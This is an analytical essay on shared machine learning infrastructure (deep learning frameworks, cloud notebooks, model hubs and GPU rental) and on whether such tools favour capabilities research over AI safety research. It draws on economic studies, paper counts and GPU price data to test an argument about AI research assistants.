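# Shared machine learning research infrastructure and who has benefited from it

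## What is shared machine learning infrastructure, and what is its history used to argue?

Shared machine learning infrastructure is the set of general-purpose tools and services that many research groups use and that belong to no single project. Four kinds have spread since about 2010. A deep learning framework, such as Google's TensorFlow or Meta's PyTorch, is software for defining a neural network, calculating how to adjust it, and running it on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. A cloud notebook is a web page for writing and running code on a remote machine, sometimes with a free GPU. Google's Colab is the best-known example. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a website where anyone can download trained models. The fourth kind is GPU rental, which cloud companies sell by the hour.

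The history of these tools is relevant to a dispute about AI research assistants, which are AI systems that help with research in general by writing code, running experiments or reviewing literature. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI expect these assistants to help capabilities research, which makes AI systems perform better, more than safety research, which tries to make them controllable, understandable or less likely to cause serious harm. The history of the four older tools offers a way to check that expectation.

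### One student project, now and in 2010

Suppose a master's student notices that chatbots often drop a correct answer when the user insists it is wrong, and she wants to know whether a little extra training would stop this. She downloads an open-weight model from a model hub. Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters (the "weights") of such a model, and this one has seven billion. A company has already paid for its pre-training, the long and expensive first training on a huge body of text. She only needs to fine-tune it, a much cheaper further training that adapts a model to a task. She writes about a hundred lines of code in PyTorch, tries them on a smaller model in a free notebook, finds two bugs, and rents a large GPU for one night to do the full run.

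In 2010 the project would have ended at the first step, because there was no such model to download. In a 2022 summary of their interviews with 23 machine learning practitioners, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell write that working with a model of one million parameters was a substantial engineering feat a decade earlier. By 2022, any researcher with the right hardware could download one with more than 170 billion.

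A determined student could still do a good deal in 2010. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a plain network of 12 million weights on a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Dan Cireşan had begun part of the work as a PhD student. The network misread 0.35% of the test digits, the best published result at the time, and training took 114.5 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The card ran the training steps about 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, so the same run would have taken about six months without it. The model that a student today can download in a few minutes is nearly six hundred times as large.

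She also relies on the framework, perhaps without noticing, to compute the gradient that training needs. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight moved slightly. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers with a new model used to derive these formulas by hand and then code them, which was slow and prone to error. They could avoid the derivation by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network to measure the change in error, but that takes about one run per weight, or seven billion runs for a single training step on the student's model. Computer algebra programs could derive the formulas instead, but the resulting expressions can grow exponentially longer than the function itself.

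Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. The program breaks a calculation into elementary operations and applies the rules of calculus to the actual numbers as it goes. For example, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the rate at which ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) changes with x₁ is 5.5. The logarithm contributes 1/2, the product contributes 5, and the sine contributes nothing. Frameworks work backwards from the error, which yields the derivative for every weight in one pass. The idea was old by 2010, and neural network researchers had long used a special case of it, backpropagation, but their tools did not include general-purpose software for automatic differentiation. Baydin and colleagues credit projects such as Chainer and PyTorch with bringing it into the mainstream.

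She also does not have to program the GPU, because the framework comes with ready-made GPU routines. Cireşan wrote his own GPU code in CUDA, a C-like language that the chip maker NVIDIA had developed in 2007. Before CUDA, as Cireşan and colleagues explain, a programmer had to recast the whole problem as graphics operations. Their appendix includes the code for one part of the job, distorting the training images, in which the programmer decides which numbers each block of threads loads into its shared memory. Cireşan used a machine with a suitable graphics card for every run, but with the notebook she does not need one of her own.

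GPUs became available to rent that November. In a press release, Amazon Web Services (2010) described GPU processing as "out of reach" for many organisations because of its cost and the infrastructure it required. Amazon's launch post, *New EC2 Instance Type*, lists a price of $2.10 an hour for a machine with two cards, each with 3 GB of memory. The student's model needs 14 GB for its weights alone, at two bytes per weight. Still, if a rented card was about as fast as Cireşan's own, his longest run would have cost about $240, so money was a smaller obstacle than it looks. Amazon also warned in the launch post that customers would need specialised code to get the best out of the cards, and few people could write it.

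### The argument from precedent

The step from this history to AI research assistants takes five moves.

1. General-purpose research tools are open to everyone.
2. Most of the people who use them do capabilities research.
3. So most of the benefit of such tools goes to capabilities research.
4. AI research assistants are general-purpose tools.
5. So AI research assistants will mostly serve the larger and less cautious part of the field.

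This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold one or two of its steps and a few come close to its conclusion, but none of those discussed below makes the whole argument. Those who write about assistants do not base their case on what happened when frameworks, notebooks, hubs and rented GPUs spread.

The evidence for openness is good. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell write that everyone builds models with open-source software, whether a research engineer at DeepMind or a high-school student in India, and everyone they interviewed called these tools crucial to their work. This establishes that the tools are in common use, but not how much each user benefits from them.

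People often support the claim that most users do capabilities research by counting researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that there are plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 in alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The larger figure is a guess, supported by the 30,000 people who attended one conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a firmer number, based on a language model's reading of the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research, though the share has climbed steeply since 2023. The other 95.8% includes work on truthfulness, reliability, ethics and fairness as well as capabilities research. The count also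 misses the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts in which much safety research appears. It is therefore better evidence that few researchers work on safety than that most work on capabilities, although the second claim is very likely true as well.

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* gives the fullest version of the conclusion. It responds to OpenAI's proposal to train AI systems that would do alignment research. Its author thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a way to build an assistant that helps with alignment but not with AI research in general. If OpenAI's alignment team had a model that could help it study the inner workings of neural networks, the rest of the company could use the same model to make systems more powerful. A company could avoid this by building a system that is specifically better at alignment research, or by building a general one and reserving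 it for alignment, which would take a great deal of security and discipline. If companies do neither, the author expects product incentives to push them to speed up everything.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team at the time, had already conceded much of this. He argued that machine learning research will be automated anyway, at a pace that depends mostly on how capable the models are, so a system built for alignment research would not change the overall rate of progress. His argument was about how much the tool would add, and he and his critic hardly differ on who would gain from it.

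The critic also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the number of users, which is that a dangerous system is easier to build than a safe one, so a tool that helped both efforts equally would still get the dangerous one finished first. *Take 2*, a short post about building tools to help build safe AI, expects smart literature search, code assistants and "souped-up autocomplete" to favour engineering over philosophy across society as a whole. Its argument is that these tools suit engineering better, which would hold even if philosophers outnumbered engineers. One commenter in the thread *What specific thing would you do with AI alignment research* argues that if safety researchers build such a tool and start using it, every capabilities researcher will use it too. Another, in the discussion under *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning*, supports better tools for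 alignment researchers but opposes the whole idea if capabilities researchers get them equally, because the next big advance in AI may come from new concepts, and better tools for thinking would bring it closer.

*AI for AI safety* draws a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. It argues that alignment researchers benefit from being able to use the same coding, writing and brainstorming tools as everyone else, and that automated alignment research is the most important use of AI for safety.

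A recent version of the dispute is about the skills of AI models. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues that their poor judgement on messy conceptual questions and unreliability on tasks without a checkable answer hold back both safety and capabilities research, so fixing these problems for one probably fixes them for the other. A commenter replies that companies already push so hard on general research skills that outsiders can add little there, while a skill such as moral philosophy transfers only weakly to designing neural networks. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can improve a model at one kind of research without improving it at others. The history of older tools is little help here, because nobody tried to make a framework that was good for only one kind of research.

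The older tools can provide a test of the third step. If frameworks, notebooks, hubs and rented GPUs each did most for capabilities research, that is some reason to expect the same of the next general-purpose tool. But "did most for" has more than one meaning.

### Three ways to measure who benefits

A hypothetical field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 900 on capabilities and 100 on safety. It then gets a new tool that anyone can use but that suits the safety researchers slightly better. A year later, the figures look like this.

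| | Papers before | Papers after | Absolute gain | Proportional gain | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 900 | 1,350 | 450 | 50% | 90% | 88.2% |
| Safety | 100 | 180 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 11.8% |

Capabilities research gained far more papers, and someone could truthfully report that it received 85% of the increase. Safety research grew by a larger percentage, and its share of the field rose. If safety output had grown by only 30%, to 130 papers, its share would have fallen to 8.8%.

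Suppose a tool multiplies safety research output, S, by a and capabilities research output, C, by b. Safety's share of the total rises exactly when a is greater than b, whatever the starting ratio. Its absolute gain is larger than that of capabilities only when S(a − 1) exceeds C(b − 1). With nine capabilities papers for every safety paper, safety research would need a proportional gain more than nine times as large to add more papers, such as over 450% against 50%.

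So if "most of the benefit" means the absolute gain, the third step of the argument is nearly automatic. It holds for any tool that helps everyone about equally, and it would hold for better office chairs. That makes it a weak premise for a worry about the balance between the two kinds of research. The worry needs the stronger claim that capabilities research gains proportionally more, and no headcount can establish that. It takes evidence about what each group did with the tool. (An equal gain for both would leave the shares where they were, which is reassuring only if safety work speeds up as readily as the work it has to keep pace with.)

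Papers are a crude unit, too. Eighty more safety papers might contain one important result or none.

### Size, caution and topic

The last step of the argument uses a phrase that the first three steps don't support. Those steps are about capabilities research, which is a topic, but the conclusion is about "the larger and less cautious part of the field", which is a group of people described by its size and conduct.

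Even a group's size depends on what one counts, because a group with few people can have enormous computing power. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from one 2021 conference. They found that teams with industry authors used machines about five times as powerful as those other teams used. Teams drawn only from industry trained around 81% of large-scale models in 2022. The reasons they give for this divide include money, engineering staff, access to data centres and a commercial focus, none of which concerns how careful researchers are.

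Research topic does not divide organisations into safety and capabilities groups either, because the same ones do both. In the conference data of *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These companies also build some of the most capable models in the world. A single piece of work can also belong to both categories. The student's fine-tuned chatbot, which no longer gives in to a stubborn user, could appear in a safety paper or a product announcement. The standard example, which *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* also uses, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers adopted it to make models behave as intended, and it also made them more capable in general.

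A safety label also doesn't identify everyone who is concerned about harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten venues. It counts safety, ethics and race as separate subjects and checks which abstracts mention harm to people. A researcher who spends a career documenting how a system harms its users may never publish a paper that a scheme like this would classify as safety.

A laboratory's caution shows in its conduct, such as whether it tests a model before release, holds it back if the tests go badly, and protects it from theft. Two groups that work on the same topic with the same free tools can differ completely in how cautious they are. Communities can also be more or less cautious. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell argue that if an influential open-source community disregards concerns about releasing powerful systems, developers of high-risk models become much more likely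 to publish them.

The argument from precedent therefore concludes that AI research assistants will mostly help capabilities researchers, and that they will mostly help careless researchers. Data on papers and usage can help test the first claim, but paper counts are no use for testing the second. A laboratory with a huge capabilities programme and strict habits about testing and release would be evidence for the first claim and against the second.

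## Who gained from free deep learning frameworks?

Frameworks are a good first test of whether capabilities research gets most of the benefit of a shared tool, because almost everyone who trains neural networks uses one and an economist has estimated in dollars what the release of TensorFlow was worth to employers. That estimate relies on share prices, which researchers don't have, so the evidence for them is less direct. It consists mainly of the tasks they no longer had to do themselves once they had a framework, and how quickly they adopted it.

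### What a framework does

A framework treats a model as a graph of simple calculations, such as multiplications and additions, connected by lines that carry results from one to the next. It uses the graph to work out derivatives and to choose a GPU routine for each step.

A model with two weights, w and b, is enough to show how the derivatives work. It predicts p = wx + b, and its error is E = (p − t)², where t is the right answer. If w = 3, b = 1, x = 2 and t = 10, the framework computes p = 7 and then E = 9 as it goes forwards through the graph.

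It then works backwards. The derivative of the error with respect to the prediction is 2(p − t) = −6, so a tiny rise in the prediction lowers the error by six times as much. Raising w moves the prediction by x = 2 times the change in w, so the derivative for w is −6 × 2 = −12. Raising b moves the prediction by the same amount, so the derivative for b is −6. Raising w by 0.01, to 3.01, lowers the error by about 0.12, to 8.8804, which matches the derivative for w.

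The framework computed the −6 once and used it for both weights. It reuses intermediate results the same way in a model with billions of weights, so a single backward pass is enough. To train the model, the program then moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 3.6 and b becomes 1.3, which raises the prediction to 8.5 and lowers the error from 9 to 2.25.

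A framework's developers write the derivative rule for each operation once, so users can combine those operations in new ways without deriving the gradients themselves. This mattered most to people who tried many designs and discarded most of them.

Frameworks also saved users the work of writing fast GPU routines. In The Gradient's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, Horace He, then a student at Cornell, explained that frameworks do little of the heavy computing themselves. They break the computational graph into chunks and pass these to libraries, usually from the hardware maker, such as Nvidia's cuDNN. Engineers had put thousands of hours into those libraries.

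Free deep learning frameworks support popular operations best, so people with conventional ideas gained more from them than people with unconventional ones. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran on GPUs about a hundred times slower than an ideal implementation. Methods that need derivatives of derivatives could also be orders of magnitude slower in TensorFlow and PyTorch than in a framework built for them, such as JAX. Both safety and capabilities research include conventional and unconventional work. For example, a safety researcher who studies why an ordinary chatbot misbehaves needs the same operations as the company that trained it.

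### From Theano to PyTorch

Academic groups wrote the first widely used frameworks. Theano came from the University of Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley. Torch was older than both, and its users had to write in Lua, which few scientists knew.

In 2011 Google developed its own system, DistBelief, to train networks across thousands of processor cores. Dean and Monga (2015) wrote in *TensorFlow* that DistBelief was difficult to configure, handled little besides neural networks, and depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. Google replaced it with TensorFlow, releasing the new system on 9 November 2015 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Google's own deep learning researchers were already using TensorFlow for their experiments, so outsiders got much the same tool, though without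 Google's data centres.

Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch the following year, and it was easier to experiment with than TensorFlow. At the time, TensorFlow users had to describe the whole graph and then run it in a separate session, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch builds the graph while the program runs, so a user can pause at any line and inspect the values. Google had also changed TensorFlow's commands for defining a network several times, which annoyed users.

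Horace He measured the result by counting how many papers from the main machine learning conferences mentioned either framework. He left out papers with authors at Google or Facebook, and papers that mentioned both.

| Conference | PyTorch 2018 | PyTorch 2019 | TensorFlow 2018 | TensorFlow 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 82 | 280 | 116 | 125 |
| NAACL (language) | 12 | 66 | 34 | 21 |
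| ACL (language) | 26 | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| ICLR (general) | 24 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ICML (general) | 23 | 69 | 40 | 53 |

PyTorch's share of these papers across the five conferences rose from 38% to 67% in one year. He had just finished an internship on the PyTorch team, but he collected the data independently and published his code.

Companies moved to PyTorch more slowly than researchers did. Between 2018 and 2019, employers posted 1,541 new listings on public job boards seeking TensorFlow skills and 1,437 seeking PyTorch skills. Companies needed models to run on phones and on servers without Python, and TensorFlow supported this better. They also cared more about speed, since a 10% faster program makes little difference to most researchers but can save a large company millions.

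The rivalry between TensorFlow and PyTorch was good for users. By the end of 2018, Google had announced that TensorFlow would run line by line by default, as PyTorch did, and PyTorch had gained a way to turn a program into a fixed graph for use in products. Researchers had shown they could switch frameworks within a year, so each company had to copy what they liked about the other's software.

PyTorch has kept its lead. Meta (2025) reports that it accounts for 70% of AI research implementations and 63% of "training models", though Meta created the framework and published these figures on its recruitment site. Neither Meta's percentages nor the 2019 counts separate safety research from other research. They make it very likely that safety researchers and other researchers use the same software, but they do not show how much more work either group got done as a result.

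### What TensorFlow's release was worth to employers

In *Engineering value*, Rock (2022) treated the release of TensorFlow as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some companies more than others. Few people had expected Google to give the software away. It made deep learning easier to learn, so employers could expect to find more people with the skill and pay them less. Rock examined whether investors then valued companies that already had some AI expertise more highly.

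Rock used LinkedIn data with more than 180 million job records and more than 52 million records of the skills that members list on their profiles. For each quarter from 2014 to 2017, he added up the AI skills of every publicly traded company's staff and matched the total to the company's accounts and market value. He excluded Google. People omit skills from their profiles, and some exaggerate, so Rock treats the totals as a relative index rather than an exact measure.

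His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes between groups. Suppose that companies with AI staff gained $3 billion in value after the release, and similar companies without AI staff gained $2 billion. A rising stock market could explain the $2 billion that both gained. The remaining $1 billion is the estimated effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Rock used the amount of AI skill instead of a simple yes or no, so his main equation has roughly this form:

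market value = β₁ × assets + β₂ × education + β₃ × AI skill + β₄ × (AI skill, after the release only) + other skills + company effect + quarter effect

The company effect controls for permanent differences between companies, and the quarter effect controls for whatever happened to all of them at once. β₄ therefore measures the extra value that investors attached to AI skill once TensorFlow was free. Rock estimates it at $7.2 million to $11.2 million for each 1% more AI skill, depending on which other skills and trends he controls for. His headline figure is about $11 million, for companies that had assets to combine with the skill. The gap between companies with and without AI skill showed no notable trend before the release and began to widen around the end of 2015.

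Most of the money went to a small group of companies. At the end of 2015, fewer than half of the companies had any AI skills on record. When Rock dropped the fifth of companies with the most AI skills, the estimate fell to between $3.1 million and $3.3 million per 1%, and it was significant only at the looser 10% level. He took this to mean that large companies account for much of the effect, though he had divided the companies by AI skill, which tends to go with size but isn't the same thing.

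A second method, which builds a closer comparison group from a weighted mix of companies without AI staff, gave an average gain of about $1.6 billion for the 605 companies with any AI skills. For the 60 that already had deep learning skills, the average was $14.3 billion, with a standard error of $4.9 billion. Sixty companies is a small sample for such a large estimate, so I trust its direction more than its size.

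Rock found no sign that the companies had become more productive. Between 2014 and 2017, those with more AI skill didn't have reliably higher revenue than their assets and workforce would predict. His explanation is that investors expected companies that had already paid for data, computers and AI projects to be able to staff them more cheaply, which made what those companies owned worth more. Economists call such assets complements because owning them makes a tool more valuable.

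It is less certain that TensorFlow was the cause. Rock ran the same test on other skills, such as management, advertising and data science, and saw no comparable jump at the time of the release. A general rise in the value of skilled companies is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a wave of enthusiasm for AI could have lifted the same companies at about the same time. In March 2016, four months after the release, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in front of a huge audience. Rock tried to account for this momentum by controlling for each company's recent market value, which reduced the estimate to the bottom of its range but didn't eliminate it. He accepts that something else may have made AI skills more plentiful in the same months.

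Rock's study provides little evidence about whether researchers gained, because it relies on market value, which university laboratories, non-profit institutes and most start-ups do not have. In those years safety research took place mainly in universities, small non-profits and Google-owned DeepMind, so almost none of it could appear in the sample. Market value also reflects expected profit, while a researcher might gain by saving a month or running an experiment that was impossible before. Even within the sample, the measure of AI skill includes both engineers who improve advertising and scientists who publish new methods. The study is good evidence that a free tool can enrich those who already own the resources that complement it, but applying that finding to capabilities and safety research requires separate evidence about what each group owned.

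### Why companies give frameworks away

Rock reports that when Google released TensorFlow, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the company was trying to attract developers and new hires. Graduates who have used a company's software for years need less training when they join. A company can also be at a disadvantage in hiring if researchers prefer another framework. In 2019, The Gradient noted that many of the researchers Google wanted to hire already preferred PyTorch.

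Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, examined 43 AI software projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. He drew on the companies' pitches and blog posts, a questionnaire and interviews. Companies hoped to attract outside contributors, cut their development costs and influence industry standards. Individual developers within the companies had often pushed for the donation. Osborne also cites Mark Zuckerberg, who told Meta's shareholders that PyTorch had "been very valuable for us" because Meta could easily use outside research written in it.

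Companies that hoped to get free labour by opening up their frameworks have had mixed results. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counted code changes in TensorFlow, in PyTorch up to 2022, and in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for using pretrained models. In all three, the company that ran the project wrote about 80% of the changes. TensorFlow still attracted many outside developers. *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems* (2025), a conference paper that traces who edited the same files, identified 4,220 developers over nearly ten years, of whom only 979 used a Google address. Another 1,386 used Gmail, and many of these were academics or start-up founders.

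Neutral ownership did little to change this. Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in September 2022, and Osborne cites a study that found total activity didn't rise afterward. Meta contributed less, chip makers contributed more, and app developers and cloud providers contributed as much as before.

Demand for rented computing is a motive with better evidence behind it. Google sells cloud services and designed its own chips, called TPUs, to run TensorFlow well. *Stellar Skills* (Menaguale, 2025) tested whether giving TensorFlow away brought Google customers, using US job advertisements to track which cloud providers' skills employers wanted. After November 2015, demand for Google Cloud skills grew faster than before, while growth slowed for Amazon's and Microsoft's. Google's financial statements and earnings calls from that quarter showed no sign of large price cuts that might explain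 the change. In a 2024 survey of US developers, those who knew TensorFlow were about twice as likely to use Google Cloud at work, although some may have learned TensorFlow because their employer was already a Google customer.

Menaguale also studied pay, using a subset of 366,547 advertisements that stated a salary. Before the release, advertisements that asked for Google Cloud skills offered a premium. In her main estimate, the fixed part of that premium fell by 84%, from $24,005 to $3,869 a year. Her model also includes a trend over time, which turned in favour of Google skills after the release, so the fall in pay that applicants saw was smaller. The fall fits Rock's account, in which employers gain because a scarce skill becomes common, so workers who already had the skill may have lost some of their advantage.

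These results come from one release by one company, and in 2015 Google was a latecomer to cloud computing, which makes fast growth easier. Still, they are the closest thing to a direct test of the cloud motive, and they support it.

Google's competitors joined for the same reason. Nvidia began contributing heavily to TensorFlow in 2017, and AMD, Amazon and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, followed in 2018. *Towards Understanding Open and Coopetitive Platform Ecosystems* describes them as more or less forced to join, because customers would go elsewhere if TensorFlow ran badly on a company's chips or cloud service. The paper's account of who worked with whom is based on records of code changes. Its claim that Google and Nvidia had become the biggest beneficiaries by 2023 is plausible, but it is based on interviews, news coverage and inference, without a comparison of revenues.

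A broader study, *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation*, examines how the stock market reacts when a company makes its code public, using data on 1,281 listed US companies and 168,000 GitHub code repositories. In slides for ABFER (2025), an Asian research network in finance and economics, a discussant objected that the study establishes correlation, not causation. The sample partly supports this objection, since the 18% of listed companies that publish code make up 68% of total market value and 80% of research spending. These companies would be worth a great deal whether or not they gave software away, so the link between openness and value is weaker evidence of companies' motives than Menaguale's before-and-after comparison.

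The automated tests that check each change to PyTorch cost more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026). Meta and Amazon's cloud division pay the largest shares, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others. Nearly all of these companies sell chips or computing time and gain most from customers who use a lot of both, so they have a reason to tune the software for very large training runs. Most of these runs are in industry. A university group that studies a small model benefits from the same upkeep without paying for it, and the sponsors have no commercial reason to care whether the group studies safety or capabilities.

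## Did free notebooks and rented GPUs widen access to computing power?

A free framework still needs a processor to run on, and good processors are expensive. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) priced a single Nvidia A100, a GPU common in university laboratories, at $19,000. Free notebooks and hourly rental let people use a GPU without buying one, so almost anyone with an internet connection can now run small experiments. Notebooks and rental did little for large experiments, and over the same years the most expensive research moved from universities to companies.

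### What a free notebook provides

When a user picks a GPU from a menu in Google's Colab, Google starts a virtual machine with a GPU attached. The virtual machine is an isolated portion of a larger computer in one of Google's data centres. Google wipes it when the session ends, so users have to save their results elsewhere.

Google can afford to offer free notebooks because it promises very little. Its 2025 terms did not guarantee free users a GPU or a particular GPU model. Google disconnected idle notebooks and ended active sessions after 12 hours at most. It published no exact limits because it changed them with demand, and it favoured people working at the keyboard over long unattended jobs. It also barred some uses, such as mining cryptocurrency.

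Kaggle, a data science competition site that Google also owns, instead sets a weekly limit on GPU time. In 2025, a user who had verified a phone number got about 30 hours a week, in sessions of up to 12 hours, and could choose a machine with two GPUs. The weekly limit suits anyone who has to plan a week's experiments.

The usual free GPU on both services was Nvidia's T4, released in 2018 with 16 GB of memory. The seven-billion-weight model in the student's chatbot project fills 14 GB before training starts. She can still fine-tune it by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which shrinks the model to 3.5 GB, and training only a small set of added weights. Free software for doing this appeared in 2023 and probably helped notebook users as much as a better GPU would have.

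There is little evidence about who these users are. Google said in May 2023 that more than seven million people, including students, used Colab, but that total does not separate teenagers who ran one tutorial from doctoral students who use it daily, or show what anyone was working on. Most university researchers seem to rely on GPUs that their institutions own, as respondents typically did when Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and inter-university chat channels, so it probably missed most people with no AI group around them, who have the most to gain from a free notebook. One respondent, a professor at an American liberal arts college, came close to that position, with no computing cluster and only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

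### How GPU rental works

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs alongside other kinds of computing. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Runpod, known in the industry as neoclouds, mainly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match people who have idle GPUs with people who want them. These rentals are often cheaper but less dependable.

The price of renting the same chip can vary widely between providers. In October 2026, Amazon charged $6.88 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices*, 2026). That was two and a half times the $2.74 an hour recorded that month by an index of completed rentals at specialist clouds (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Customers who already keep their data and accounts with Amazon may find it easier to pay the higher price than to move.

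The terms of a rental affect the price too. Customers can start an on-demand machine when they like, if one is free, and stop paying when they finish. Interruptible machines, which Amazon calls spot instances, are spare capacity that a provider usually sells at a discount and can take back at short notice, so jobs on them have to save their progress regularly. If a job saves every hour, an interruption sets it back by half an hour on average, plus the wait for another machine. That delay hardly matters for an overnight fine-tuning run, but a run spread over 64 GPUs usually stops when any one of its machines is taken back.

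Contracts for reserved machines can run for as long as five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that customers rent most GPUs under such contracts, and that most large specialist clouds prefer commitments of at least a year. Amazon also sells prepaid blocks of time, at $5.97 per H100 in October 2026.

The lowest hourly price is the hardest for a small customer to get. At $2.35 an hour, the typical one-year price in March 2026, one H100 costs $20,586 for the year. Providers usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so the customer must commit to about $165,000, and a typical contract requires a quarter of that in advance. A student who needs one GPU for ten hours would pay about $35 at $3.53 an hour, the median advertised on-demand rate that EconoTimes reported for mid-October.

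### What an H100 has cost since 2023

The H100 has been the rental market's benchmark GPU since soon after its release in 2022. The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes an average price across the whole rental market, which gives more weight to the large clouds, and a price range for one-year contracts, which comes from a survey of buyers and sellers.

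| Period | Market average, per GPU-hour | One-year contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of H100 contract prices fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, as providers with plenty of GPUs competed to keep them busy. The price of a one-year contract then rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026, although most people had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push H100 prices lower still.

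SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in GPU rental prices to demand from popular open-weight models, image and video generators, and above all AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Supply also tightened as memory chips became several times more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed new data centres. If this account is right, demand from AI assistants raised the price of the GPUs that researchers rent.

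SemiAnalysis brokers some rentals itself and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in this market. Its figure may also overstate the rise in some regions. Sources in China put the rise since October at 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026).

Rental prices have since risen and fallen. The trading platform Ornn priced an hour on an H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, as 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news story. Companies that could not get enough of the newer chips had turned back to the H100. By 16 October the index of completed rentals was at $2.74. The two figures come from different deals, so the actual fall may be larger or smaller than the difference between them.

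In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. A few days later, in the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers described AI start-ups that had rented more servers than they could use.

Even so, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rental prices had risen over the year while the price of using a finished model had fallen sharply. Companies charge for using a model by the token, a short piece of text, and cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic had lowered the price per token. Researchers who only need to question a model could do more for their money in 2026. Those who need to retrain a model, or look inside it while it runs, got less for their money because they usually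 need a GPU to themselves.

Over a longer period, the price of renting GPU memory has fallen by about 90%. Memory limits the size of model a GPU can hold. Amazon's first GPU machines, in 2010, cost 35 cents an hour per gigabyte of GPU memory. An H100, which has 80 GB, costs about 3.4 cents an hour per gigabyte when rented at $2.74 an hour.

### Who goes without when capacity sells out

A GPU shortage doesn't always raise posted prices. Providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so customers tend to be turned away before they are charged more. The market average in the table barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026, but SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February.

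The people most likely to be refused are those who want a few GPUs for a short time. Some of the largest specialist clouds stopped selling single machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers who had on-demand machines kept them running rather than risk losing them. Interruptible rental is usually cheaper, but it was expensive too, with buyers competing to pay $14 an hour for each newer B200 chip on Amazon's spot market.

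Large AI developers did much better. They dominate the four- and five-year contracts, some of which cover tens of thousands of GPUs. They also renewed their contracts on older H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The shortage most affected the kind of rental that students, independent researchers and small non-profits use. No survey has measured how many of them gave up on a project. University groups were less affected, mainly because few of them rented. In the 2024 survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The shortage will affect these groups when they next buy a server.

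### One training run at today's prices

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, for other researchers to study. The group pre-trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Few universities could give one project that many GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how long the same training would take on the hardware academics have.

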